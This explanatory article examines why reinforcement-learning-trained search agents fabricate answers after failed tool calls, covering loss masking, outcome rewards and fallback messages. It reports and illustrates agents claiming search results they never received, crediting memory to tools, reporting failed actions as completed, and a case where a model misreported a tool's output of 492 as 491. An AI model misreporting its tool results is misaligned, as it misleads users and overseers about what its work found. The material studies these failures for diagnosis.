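# Hallucination after failed tool calls in agents trained by reinforcement learning

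## How a search agent is trained and what a failed call looks like

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it has only the information stored in its weights during training, so it cannot look up this morning's news. A search agent is a language model that can write a request to a search engine, read the response, and continue writing. The request is a tool call, and the text the search engine returns is the tool result.

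A tool call can fail because a server times out, a page is blank, or a website blocks the request. The agent then gets an error, nothing, or only part of what it asked for, and sometimes it answers as if it had found something. This is a form of hallucination, the term researchers use for fluent output with no basis in fact or in the sources the model was given. It matters especially when training agents by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An agent that encounters failed calls during training will learn some way of handling them, but not necessarily an honest one.

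Nathan Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* describes how a model uses a tool such as a search engine. The model can only emit tokens, so the software around it, called the harness, picks out the request, runs it, and appends the result to the context, which is the text on which the model bases its next token. A real search result, an error and a stock apology therefore all reach the model as text.

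### One rollout, step by step

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to answer factual questions using a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model writes its reasoning, search queries and final answer in three different pairs of tags, and the harness puts search results in a fourth. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, with the model's text, its tool calls and the results in order.

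Jin and colleagues print a rollout in which the model is asked for the city and state where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. The model first reasons about what it needs to find, then writes the query "Curious fragrance information". The harness stops the model at the closing search tag, runs the query and inserts a Wikipedia passage that attributes the perfume to Britney Spears. The model writes that it now needs her birthplace and searches for "Britney Spears birthplace". The next passage gives McComb, Mississippi. This already answers the question, but the model runs a third search, on McComb, and gets a passage that places the town in Pike County, Mississippi. The model then writes "McComb, Mississippi" between answer tags and the rollout ends. A version of the model that Jin and colleagues trained without search wrongly named Beyoncé as the singer and answered Houston.

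The loop allows four actions by default, and each search uses one. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness appends a stock line ("My action is not correct. Let me rethink.") and lets the model continue. The published loop has no similar check on the search engine and puts whatever it returns between the result tags. The prompt covers reasoning, searching and answering, but gives the model no agreed way to report that a search returned nothing useful.

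Agents can now make many more tool calls. Lambert cites Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026. In some of its training environments, a single rollout can span thousands of tool calls. The parts are the same, but more calls mean more chances for one to fail.

### From a score to an update

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token in any context. Training needs a score for each rollout. Jin and colleagues use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The reward is 1 if that answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, point out that this requires only tasks with reference answers and a reliable scoring rule, so nobody has to write out an expert's search for the model to imitate.

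The reward rule can reject a defensible answer and reward one that the search results may not support. Asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the trained model found a passage about a self-titled record often known as "The Blue Album" and answered "Weezer". This counted as a failure because the reference answer was "The Blue Album". Another question asked whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II was older. The model wrote that it had found Hoyer's birth date, December 7, 1973, but the search results printed by Jin and colleagues contain no birth date for him. They abridged the results, so the date may have been in the omitted part, or it may have come from the model's memory. The final answer was right, so an outcome reward would be the same in either case.

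The training algorithm then subtracts a baseline from each rollout's reward to get the advantage. The update makes the model's choices in that rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger update.

Search-R1 works with either of two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward from any point in a rollout, and computes the advantage from the gap between the predicted and actual reward. It also clips each update to limit how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several rollouts of the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no second network. If two of five attempts at the perfume question end in "McComb, Mississippi", the average reward is 0.4, and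 the advantage is +0.6 for those two and −0.4 for the other three, before the rescaling that most implementations add.

Under both algorithms, a loss mask excludes tool results from the training loss, so the update applies only to tokens the model wrote. According to Lambert, this is usual in training for tool use.

The model searched more often as training went on, and searching improved its answers. Averaged over seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter version reached 43.1% exact match, compared with 27.6% for its counterpart without search. This training rewards the model for relying on whatever appears between the result tags.

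### A summariser between search and agent

Search results are long, and they accumulate in an agent's context with every call. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RECON* that raw passages take more computation to process, and that the irrelevant material in them lowers accuracy and raises the risk of hallucination. They add a second language model to the Search-R1 loop to summarise search results. After each search, it condenses five retrieved passages into a short text, and the agent sees only that text. With the 7-billion-parameter agent, the average context shrank by 35%, from about 948 tokens to 620, and the average time per question fell from 28.8 seconds to 19.9. Exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.4% for that agent and from 30.3% to 34.7% for the 3-billion-parameter agent.

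Xu and colleagues trained the summariser beforehand, first to pick out relevant passages and then to imitate about 1.5 million summaries by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. They froze it while the agent trained, so the agent's reward never corrects the summariser, and only the agent can adapt to systematic errors in the summaries. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to use no outside knowledge and to keep a consistent tone and structure. The instructions include no wording for when the passages contain nothing useful, so a summariser trained on the resulting summaries has no obvious way to flag this.

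A summariser adds another point of failure. Its server may time out, or it may receive an empty page. A website may block automated visitors, a provider may enforce a rate limit, or the summarising model may decline the content. The summary may also reach its length limit and stop partway. RECON ran on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so it could not encounter blocked sites, but agents on the live web must expect them. Li and colleagues list junk results and blocked sites among the conditions from which an agent must learn to recover.

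The loop that Xu and colleagues publish is pseudocode, and it goes straight from summarising to inserting, with no step for handling errors. A working system would catch an error somewhere, and a programmer would have to decide what text to insert in place of the summary. Often the easiest choice is a fallback message, which is stock text in the format of an ordinary summary, because the rest of the software expects that format.

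### The same rollout with a failed call

The perfume question can also be run with a summariser between the search engine and the agent. The first search gives the agent Britney Spears's name, so it searches for her birthplace. The engine retrieves the right passage, which mentions McComb, but the summariser fails and the agent never sees the passage. The text it sees instead depends on how the summariser failed and on what the programmer wrote for that case. The four texts below are invented examples.

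| Kind of text | What appears between the result tags (invented) |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | "ERROR: the summariser timed out after 30 seconds. This search returned no results." |
| Empty result | Nothing at all |
| Fallback message worded like a finding | "Summary for 'Britney Spears birthplace': the available sources give no specific information on where the singer was born." |
| Partial result | "Britney Spears is an American singer whose perfume Curious appeared in 2004. She grew up in Kentwood, Louisiana." |

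Each of these is a failed call because it did not return what the agent asked for, whether or not the returned text reports an error. After the explicit error, the agent should try again, which takes one more action. The empty result is ambiguous because the search may have found nothing or may never have finished.

The fallback message resolves that ambiguity wrongly, because it reads like the result of a search that found too little, when the right passage was there and the summariser didn't finish processing it. The agent may repeat the message to the user as a fact about the sources, or give up on search and answer from memory. Every word of the partial result is true, but the sentence that mentions McComb fell beyond the length limit. Because the cut came at the end of a sentence, there is no sign that text is missing. The partial result also contains "Kentwood, Louisiana", which has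 the right form for an answer to the question.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) divides failures by whether the response declares them. A signalled failure, such as a timeout or a server error, has an error status. An unsignalled failure has a success status but unusable content, such as a null, a redacted value or text that breaks off before the value. The agent can recognise a signalled failure from the status alone, but it has to infer an unsignalled one from content that may contain little evidence of it. The Search-R1 format has no status field, only text between tags, so the agent has to recognise every failure from the wording. The fallback message and the partial result look exactly like summaries, whereas an explicit error looks nothing like an encyclopaedia passage.

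Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, reach a similar explanation from experiments with files, databases and web requests. They argue that a permission error is hard to mistake for data, whereas a plausible fragment passes whatever check the agent makes on first reading. The agent then bases its answer on the faulty data without retrying or flagging a problem, which they call silent ingestion. When they kept the point of failure fixed and changed only the text returned there, agents fabricated more than twice as often after misleading partial data as after a plain denial.

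Text that starts or breaks off abruptly is also a poor sign that a call has failed. In the rollouts that Jin and colleagues print, Wikipedia passages often begin mid-sentence, and their harness caps each retrieved text at 500 tokens. An agent trained this way has received many incomplete texts that were good evidence.

### Fabrication and honest failure

If the agent answers "Kentwood, Louisiana", or guesses "Houston, Texas", the answer is a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer asserted as fact. The term does not imply intent to deceive. In an honest failure, the agent reports that it could not get the information. Here, it would say that its search for the singer's birthplace did not work, so it cannot name the city.

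In one of Search-R1's own examples, the model fabricated an answer without any software failure. The model was asked which award an expansion of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" had been a finalist for. Three searches returned passages about the article, and none of the text printed in the paper mentions an award. The model answered "National Magazine Award", but the reference answer was the Pulitzer Prize.

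Sethi and colleagues illustrate which failures count as honest with a tool that should return a bank balance but returns a garbled string. An agent that invents a balance of $4,182.30 fabricates, and so does one that passes the garbled string on as the balance. An agent that reports an unreadable value is honest. An agent that claims to have no access to account balances gives no false figure, but Sethi and colleagues call this an unfaithful refusal and count it as dishonest, because the tool is meant for looking up balances. Kaynar and colleagues define honest failure more loosely and include runs that end with no answer at all.

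A correct answer is awkward to grade when the search didn't support it. Spears is famous, so after the summariser failed, a model could easily produce "McComb, Mississippi" from memory and add that the search had confirmed it. Kaynar and colleagues grade the final answer against the truth, so they would mark it correct. Sethi and colleagues avoid this by using fictional accounts, patients and flights, which a model can't know from memory. Search-R1's exact-match reward would give the remembered answer a full point despite the false claim about the search, while an honest report of the failure would get zero, the same as "Houston, Texas".

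## What masking tool output prevents and what it still lets the model learn

The loss mask keeps tool results out of the training loss, so the model doesn't learn to write misleading fallback messages. But under the training objective, it still learns what to write after them.

### The masked objective

Jin and colleagues treat a whole rollout, search results included, as one sequence of tokens, y. The question and instructions are x. Each token yₜ has an indicator I(yₜ), which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the search engine returned it. Under PPO, training adjusts the model's weights θ to maximise

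> J(θ) = E [ (1/N) · Σₜ I(yₜ) · min( ρₜ·Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aₜ ) ]

Here E is the average over questions and rollouts, N is the number of tokens the model wrote, and Aₜ is the advantage of token t. The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the current policy given x and all earlier tokens, y<ₜ, written π(yₜ | x, y<ₜ), divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Once a token's probability has moved by a fraction ε in the direction its advantage favours, clipping stops that token from contributing further to the update. Search-R1 sets ε to 0.2.

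The GRPO version averages the same quantity over a group of rollouts and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model. Jin and colleagues apply the mask to that penalty too. Their definition doesn't cover the harness's prewritten messages, such as the one about rethinking, because these came from neither the model nor the search engine. By the same reasoning, those messages would get a mask value of 0.

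At the start of an update the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest, then simplifies to

> ∇J(θ) = E [ (1/N) · Σ Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y<ₜ) ], with the sum running only over tokens the model wrote

Each term raises or lowers the probability of one token in its context, depending on the sign of the advantage. The mask determines which tokens get a term but doesn't change the context, so y<ₜ still contains every search result before token t. In *On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) note that their own masked objective excludes tool text from the loss but still lets it influence later predictions.

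Take the perfume question again, with the fallback message claiming that the available sources give no specific information on the singer's birthplace. Suppose the model then writes "McComb" from memory. The sum contains no term for the words of the message. It does contain this one:

> A · ∇ log π("McComb" | the question, the first search, the query "Britney Spears birthplace", the fallback message)

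The answer is right, so the advantage is normally positive, and the update makes the model more likely to answer from memory after a similar failure message. If the model had reported the failure instead, the update would change how likely it is to report a failure next time.

### Loss masks, attention masks and deletion

"Masking" can also refer to attention masking, which can hide the tool text from the model. These language models are transformers, which compute an internal representation (a list of numbers) for each token at each layer. A mechanism called attention lets later tokens draw on the representations of earlier ones, and an attention mask blocks some of those connections. Blocking every connection from a tool result to later tokens would make the model write as if the result weren't there, as would deleting the result from the context. A loss mask leaves the result in the context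 and the connections intact.

| Treatment of a tool result | Can later tokens depend on it? | Does training cover writing it? | Do gradients from later tokens pass through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss mask | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss mask and full attention mask | No | No | No |
| Deletion | No | No | No |

Hiding every result would protect the model from bad fallback messages, but it would also make search pointless.

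The probability of "McComb" depends on the representations of the tokens in the fallback message, and the model computes those representations with the same weights it uses for everything else. The gradient for "McComb" therefore passes back through the message. As the last column of the table indicates, the update can change how the model represents the message as well as what it writes next. To prevent this, a programmer would have to explicitly stop the gradient at the tool text, and the Search-R1 objective doesn't include that step. The chain rule guarantees that this path exists, but doesn't determine how much the model learns through it.

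### What the mask does prevent

Without the mask, each token of a retrieved passage would add a term to the update, multiplied by the rollout's advantage. After a right answer, the update would make the model more likely to write that passage. After a wrong answer, it would make the passage less likely, even if the passage was accurate and the model had misread it. Neither change has much to do with searching well, since the model chose the query and not the passage. Search results can also be as long as the model's own text, so these terms could make up a large part of the update.

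Deng and colleagues add that tool text is unlike what the model would write unprompted (it is outside the model's own distribution). Training the model to predict such text creates a mismatch between training and use, and may lead the model to memorise particular results.

Jin and colleagues used PPO to train models with and without the mask. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 0.431 exact match with the mask and 0.343 without it, and scored higher with the mask on all seven question sets. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it. At that size, the unmasked model was slightly ahead on two multi-step sets, Musique (0.053 against 0.049) and Bamboogle (0.104 against 0.088), although Jin and colleagues describe the masked version as consistently better. The comparison is good evidence that masking helps a search agent answer questions when search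 works, but it included no failed calls and didn't measure fabrication.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training of this kind, gives a strong reason to keep the mask on, even for a developer who suspects that it causes fabrication. The argument concerns supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example rollouts. If the loss covers tool results, the model learns to write what a tool would probably have returned instead of calling the tool and reading the answer. A web agent trained this way invents page contents, field values and confirmation screens. The loss keeps falling smoothly, so a developer who watches only the loss won't notice the problem.

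Unlike in imitation learning, the advantage in reinforcement learning can be negative, so an unmasked update sometimes makes the model less likely to generate the text of real tool results. In successful rollouts, though, the effect is the same as in imitation learning. If the model guesses correctly after a fallback message, an unmasked update makes it more likely to generate that message itself.

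Unmasking also doesn't fix the original problem. It only adds terms to the sum, so the term that rewards "McComb" after the fallback message is still there.

### Four rollouts and one fallback message

A small GRPO example shows the direction in which those terms change the model's behaviour. The model attempts the birthplace question four times, and the summariser fails every time, so all four rollouts contain the same fallback message. The model guesses in three of them and reports in the fourth that the search didn't work. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

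Deng and colleagues give the usual formula for the advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Here μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The last column of the table adds four rollouts in which the search worked and the model answered correctly, which raises μ to 0.625 and σ to about 0.48.

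| Rollout (invented) | Reward | Advantage in the group of four | Advantage in the group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback message, guesses "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| Fallback message, guesses "Houston, Texas" | 0 | −0.58 | −1.29 |
| Fallback message, guesses "New Orleans, Louisiana" | 0 | −0.58 | −1.29 |
| Fallback message, reports that the search failed | 0 | −0.58 | −1.29 |
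| Working search, answers correctly (four rollouts) | 1 | not in the group | +0.77 each |

In the group of four, the three guesses have a combined advantage of +0.58 and the honest report has −0.58, so training reinforces guessing on balance even though most of the guesses were wrong. Some software divides by n − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which changes the individual advantages to +1.5 for the correct guess and −0.5 for each of the other responses but leaves the signs the same.

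If the model can only guess or report the failure after the fallback message, the update still makes guessing more likely in the group of eight, even though the guesses now have a combined advantage of −1.81. Guesses average −0.60, against −1.29 for the honest report, so the update pushes down harder on the report. Since the two probabilities must add up to one, the probability of guessing rises. The gap between the two averages barely changes, from 0.77 in the group of four to 0.69 in the group of eight.

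The model may also be able to search again. If the summariser recovers and the second attempt leads to a right answer, that rollout also scores 1, and training makes retrying more likely. So learning from masked text isn't always harmful, because the same objective can teach the model to retry when failures are brief and it has actions left.

Under this reward, however, an honest report of failure can never get a positive advantage, because its reward is 0, the lowest possible score, and the group average can't be below 0. At best, every rollout in the group scores 0, so all the advantages are 0 and training favors neither the guesses nor the honest report. Suppose a guess has a 5% chance of being right. In a group with four guesses and one honest report, at least one guess will be right about 18.5% of the time. In those groups training pushes the model away from the honest report, and in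 the others it has no effect, so over many questions the only pressure is against honest reporting. Giving the honest report a reward above 0 would change this.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes what can happen when every attempt scores 0. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, it never samples the right one, so training with an outcome reward has no signal to correct it. In the perfume example, four answers of "Houston, Texas" would produce no update, and the model would keep making the claim.

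PPO, the default algorithm in Search-R1, gives different advantages but ranks the responses in the same order. With Jin and colleagues' settings, the advantage is roughly the final reward minus the reward that PPO's second network predicted. That network also receives the fallback message, so it can learn that rollouts containing the message usually score badly. If it predicts 0.25 after the message, a right guess gets an advantage of +0.75, and a wrong guess or an honest report gets −0.25. The low prediction removes much of the penalty for the summariser's failure, but an honest report still has a negative advantage.

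GRPO has no such correction. It gives every token in a rollout the same score, so a good search query is scored the same as the mistakes that follow it. Deng and colleagues found that late in training, around step 140, roughly 60% of incorrect rollouts began with a correct search query. They argue that the resulting conflict between updates contributes to the collapse they see in GRPO training. Failed calls should make the conflict worse, since a summariser can time out even when the query is good.

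### Training with a broken search engine

All of this is arithmetic and doesn't show whether real policies adapt to text that the mask excludes. Search-R1-style training with a deliberately broken retriever, the component that fetches passages, suggests that they do. The retriever returned three random, unrelated documents for every query. The 3-billion-parameter base models started at about 1.1 searches per question and stopped searching altogether within about 150 training steps. The random documents led the models to wrong answers and lowered their reward.

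A retriever that returned no documents had a very different effect. A 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, went from about 1.1 searches per question to about 3.2. An instruction-tuned version reached 4.5 before its output degenerated. Some other models, including those trained on the multi-step HotpotQA set, stayed close to one search per question. Empty results don't help, but they don't lower the reward either, and this recipe doesn't penalize searching.

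The runs with random documents are weaker evidence than they look, because the model could learn from the reward alone that searching doesn't help, without telling good documents from bad. The runs with an empty retriever are closer to the fallback case, because the model makes any second or third search with an empty result already in its context. However, the experiments counted searches, not fabricated answers, and included no unmasked version for comparison.

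Jin and colleagues also varied how many passages each search returned during training. The average score was 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They suggest, but didn't separately test, that five passages bring in more irrelevant material, which may teach the model to rely less on what it retrieves. If so, training can change how much a model relies on search results even when the loss excludes those results.

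### The outcome reward as the cause

In the four-rollout example, the reward discourages honesty because it gives an honest report the same score as a wrong answer. Turning off the mask would not change this, because the model-written tokens would keep the same advantages.

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on this point. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical exam questions using three search tools. Before each answer, the model writes a summary of its evidence in which every claim should cite a search result. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of the results it cites supports it. GPT-5.5 labels the claims, and its labels matched physicians' judgements on 91.3% of a sample of 300.

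Training began with supervised fine-tuning on example rollouts, with tool results masked, and continued with GRPO. In the full system, a correct answer receives credit only if the claims in the summary pass an automatic check against the results they cite, with extra reward based on how well those results support the claims. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Accuracy | Fabricated claims |
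|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Full system | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| Full system without the loss mask | 73.9% | 9.2% |
| Full system without the rewards for supported claims | 74.8% | 28.5% |

Outcome-only training made the model more accurate but nearly doubled its fabrications. In a 14-billion-parameter version, the fabrication rate also doubled, from 15.2% to 30.5%. Removing the mask from the full system roughly doubled fabrication too. If the mask had been causing fabrication, removing it would have reduced it. Removing the rewards for supported claims increased fabrication sixfold, with almost no change in accuracy.

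This is a fairly strong case that the reward is to blame, but it has two gaps. First, Chen and colleagues describe the mask as part of supervised fine-tuning and attribute the effect of removing it to the model memorising evidence at that stage, so the comparison provides little evidence about masking during reinforcement learning. Second, the fabrications they count come from ordinary rollouts in which search worked.

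Chen and colleagues ran one test that resembles a failed summariser. After training, they replaced the content of every search result with "[No relevant information found]" and measured accuracy again. The outcome-only model fell from 74.6% to 67.8%, and the full system fell from 75.1% to 54.6%. They conclude that the outcome-only model had been answering largely from memory and adding citations afterwards. Both drops are approximate, because the starting figures are identical to the averages over the full test sets, while the altered runs used 800 questions. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model admitted that its searches had found nothing.

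Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested how Search-R1 responds when its searches fail. They took 557 questions, removed from a Wikipedia index every passage that could answer them, and had the search tool reply in plain words that it had found no reliable results. Search-R1 declined to answer less than 1% of the time. It searched more, going from 2.9 calls to 4.6 on one question set and from 3.5 to 5.2 on the other, but still answered. More than nine in ten of its answers were wrong. In 72% of the episodes with wrong answers, it claimed in its reasoning to have found information that it had never received. In one case, it wrote "I found out that" after the tool had reported no reliable results four times in a row.

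Chandradevan and colleagues point to the exact-match reward, which gave Search-R1 nothing for answering "unknown". The four-rollout example predicts this behaviour in a model trained under such a reward. But the team didn't run the same test on the original Qwen2.5 model, so the result can't show how much of the behaviour came from reinforcement learning. Search-R1 was also trained with the loss mask, so its results can't separate the mask's effect from the reward's.

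### Trust in context learned earlier

An agent might also repeat a fallback message simply because language models tend to use whatever is in their context. Chandradevan and colleagues found signs of this in the seven agents they tested, mostly general-purpose models. With the ordinary search tool, which returns passages even when none is relevant, 65% of the agents' hallucinated answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage.

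The same habit helped when the tool's output was accurate. Once the tool returned a message saying it had found nothing, two Qwen3 models declined 97% of the unanswerable questions, up from 23%, without extra training or any warning that the tool might refuse. These agents seem to have taken the tool text at face value in both conditions. A fallback message worded like a finding would probably mislead them too, even if search training had not taught them to rely on it.

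Trust in context can't explain the behavior of Search-R1, which ignored a clear statement that nothing was found. It also doesn't fit Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which declined only 3.2% of the questions after the refusal, up from 1.4%, and answered 39% correctly from memory. An agent can fabricate after a failed call because it treats the tool text as true or because it ignores it, and a developer would need a different fix for each.

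Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment shows that this trust exists outside Search-R1, but not whether it comes from reinforcement learning or an earlier stage of training. They tested finished models, which may have had reinforcement learning of their own before release.

### Training on reasoning itself

The problem may have little to do with tools. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training a model to reason better also makes it more likely to hallucinate about tools. Its benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, covers 296 tools and puts the model in two situations where it can't do what the user wants. In the first, the user asks for something that requires a tool, such as the current time in a named village, but the model has no tools. In the second, it has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the model should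 say that it lacks the right tool. A judge model counts it as a hallucination if the tested model invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

Yin and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that hallucinated in 34.8% of cases with no tool and 54.7% of cases with an irrelevant tool. They trained it with GRPO on tool-use tasks and required it to reason before each action, as in the existing ReCall method. Its reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, and its hallucination rate rose to 90.2% with no tool and 100% with an irrelevant tool.

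They then trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without tools. Its mathematics improved, but both hallucination rates still rose during training. The mathematics rollouts contained no tool results to mask, so masking can't have caused the rise in tool hallucination in that run.

The pattern also appeared without new reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (distillation) hallucinated in 74.3% of the no-tool cases, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model. Switching on the optional reasoning mode in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised its rate from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool, and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool. The no-tool increase is small, and both no-tool rates are far below those of the older models, so the size of the effect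 depends heavily on the model.

Yin and colleagues repeated the tool-use training without the reasoning step, keeping the data, reward and settings the same, to separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning in general. The no-tool rate rose only to 41.4%, compared with 90.2% when the model reasoned first. They conclude that the increase has more to do with reasoning than with reinforcement learning as such. The comparison isn't quite clean, though, because the model without reasoning also learned much less, reaching a reward of 0.28 against 0.45 for the other. Some of the difference in hallucination could reflect how far each model had moved from its starting point.

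A general decline in the model's ability to follow instructions doesn't explain the result. After the ReCall training, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on a separate tool-calling test rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations before and after the mathematics training, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 at every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for the tool questions. The mathematics training had changed how the model processes tool requests even though it included none. Yin and colleagues don't claim that this fully explains the cause.

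Telling the ReCall model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on tool-use tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

None of these tests includes a failed call. Inventing a tool is a different error from inventing a real tool's result, and an agent could be prone to one without the other. Studies also disagree about how reinforcement learning affects hallucination in general. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites Yao and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, and Li and Ng, who found that reinforcement learning often increases it even after supervised fine-tuning.

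Reinforcement learning on a model that reasons doesn't have to increase fabrication, at least when the reward checks claims against their sources. Chen and colleagues' full system reasons before each search and was trained with GRPO, yet it fabricated far fewer claims after training than before.

### Whether the mask is to blame

The evidence suggests that masking tool output doesn't prevent hallucination after failed tool calls, but gives no good reason to think that masking causes it. If masking were a cause, training on tool results would have to make a model more honest after a failed call. Learning to predict tool text might help a model tell a stock apology from a real summary, but an unmasked policy gradient is a poor way to teach this because it makes real tool text less likely whenever the rollout scores badly. Chen and colleagues' comparison, though limited, is also evidence against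 masking as a cause.

No direct test has yet compared training runs that differ only in the mask while calls fail at a known rate. There also seems to be no public first-hand account of a summariser's fallback message misleading a policy during training. Each part of the mechanism has some support, but the full sequence from fallback message to learned fabrication is still an inference.

If an agent fabricates information after failed tool calls, it makes sense for the developer to leave the loss mask on and examine the fallback message and the reward instead. The fallback message determines what the model receives when a call fails, and the reward determines what it gains by guessing.

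## The hallucinations that follow a failed call

To find a fabrication after a failed call, a reader has to compare what the tool returned with what the agent later wrote about it. The fabrication is easiest to spot when the tool returned an error and the answer describes a success. It is harder to spot when the fallback message looks like a finding, or when the answer happens to be right.

### What to look for in a transcript

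The table gives an invented example of each common form. All but the last come from research on the Britney Spears perfume.

| Form | What the tool returned | What the agent told the user |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback message cited as a source | "Summary: the available sources give no specific information on where the singer was born." | "According to the sources I found, her birthplace is not publicly known." |
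| No results reported as proof of absence | An empty result for "Curious perfume discontinued" | "The perfume has never been discontinued." |
| Memory credited to the tool | "ERROR: the summariser timed out after 30 seconds." | "My search confirms that she was born in McComb, Mississippi." |
| Failed action reported as done | "403 Forbidden", after an attempt to save a file | "I have saved the answer to your shared folder." |

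When an agent cites a fallback message as evidence, the error is easy to miss because the agent has repeated the message accurately. A grader that only compares the answer with the tool result would pass it. One warning sign is a claim about "the sources" with no title, link or quotation. Another is the same phrase appearing in answers to unrelated questions, since the fallback text doesn't vary with the question.

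An empty search result doesn't prove that there is nothing to find, even if the search worked, but an agent may report it as proof. In Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment, the tool truthfully reported no reliable results, yet every question had an answer. This error does most harm when the user wants to know whether something exists, such as a safety recall, because "there is none" is then a complete and reassuring answer.

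An agent may answer from memory but credit the answer to the tool. Search-R1 did this when it claimed to have found information after its tool had reported nothing. To catch this error, the reader has to look for each name, date and quotation in the full log of tool results, because a detail that appears in none of them came from somewhere else.

An agent can report a failed action as done when it uses a tool meant to change something, such as by saving a file or sending a message. The reader needs some confirmation that the change took place, such as a file name or message number. A success status may not be enough, because some tools return one as soon as the action starts.

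Sometimes a model invents a tool result when there is none. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier Claude models often wrote invented tool calls and results as if a database or command line had run the calls. This text can look just like a real result, so the reader should check it against the harness's log rather than the model's message.

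### The tool that returned 492

One of the best-studied cases is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A system card reports a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic used other models to probe Opus 4.6 in an automated audit and found that it sometimes misreported wrong or surprising tool results, usually by claiming that the tool had returned the expected result.

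In the published example, the model was solving a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and its tool returned 492. This counts as a failed call, although nothing in the result marked it as wrong. The model wrote to the user that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer but not the tool's output. A user who wanted to know whether the tool worked would have missed the bug.

Anthropic first examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks it into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. They then computed an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the final output.

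The graph showed two competing mechanisms for producing the number. One used the tool result, through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other, through a feature for numbers ending in 91, used an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool. The second mechanism prevailed, and the model wrote 491. Anthropic concludes that this happened because the model attended to its own computation instead of the tool result, and not because it intended to deceive.

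Features for deception and mistakes became active on the tokens after "491". Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe internal activity in words. Its description of the activity at the token after "491" included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They infer that the model recognised the discrepancy after writing the number, and represented its own statement as misleading.

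The graph is good evidence about why the model produced 491 instead of 492 in this episode, but it doesn't explain why the model presented the number as the tool's output or continued without a correction. If a model recognises a false statement one token later, it could still add that the tool had returned 492. Anthropic found no evidence that the habit spreads to other kinds of deception, though it calls such spread a theoretical concern.

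Anthropic doesn't mention loss masks in its account of the case, and its proposed cause doesn't depend on one, because a remembered answer can outweigh tool text whether or not the model was trained on that text. An outcome reward could strengthen the habit, since "491" is the right answer, but Anthropic doesn't report what reward the model received on tasks like this.

The 492 case also differs from one in which a summariser times out. A timeout gives the model no number that conflicts with its memory, so the model would probably be even more likely to answer from memory.

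### Monitoring and checks that never took place

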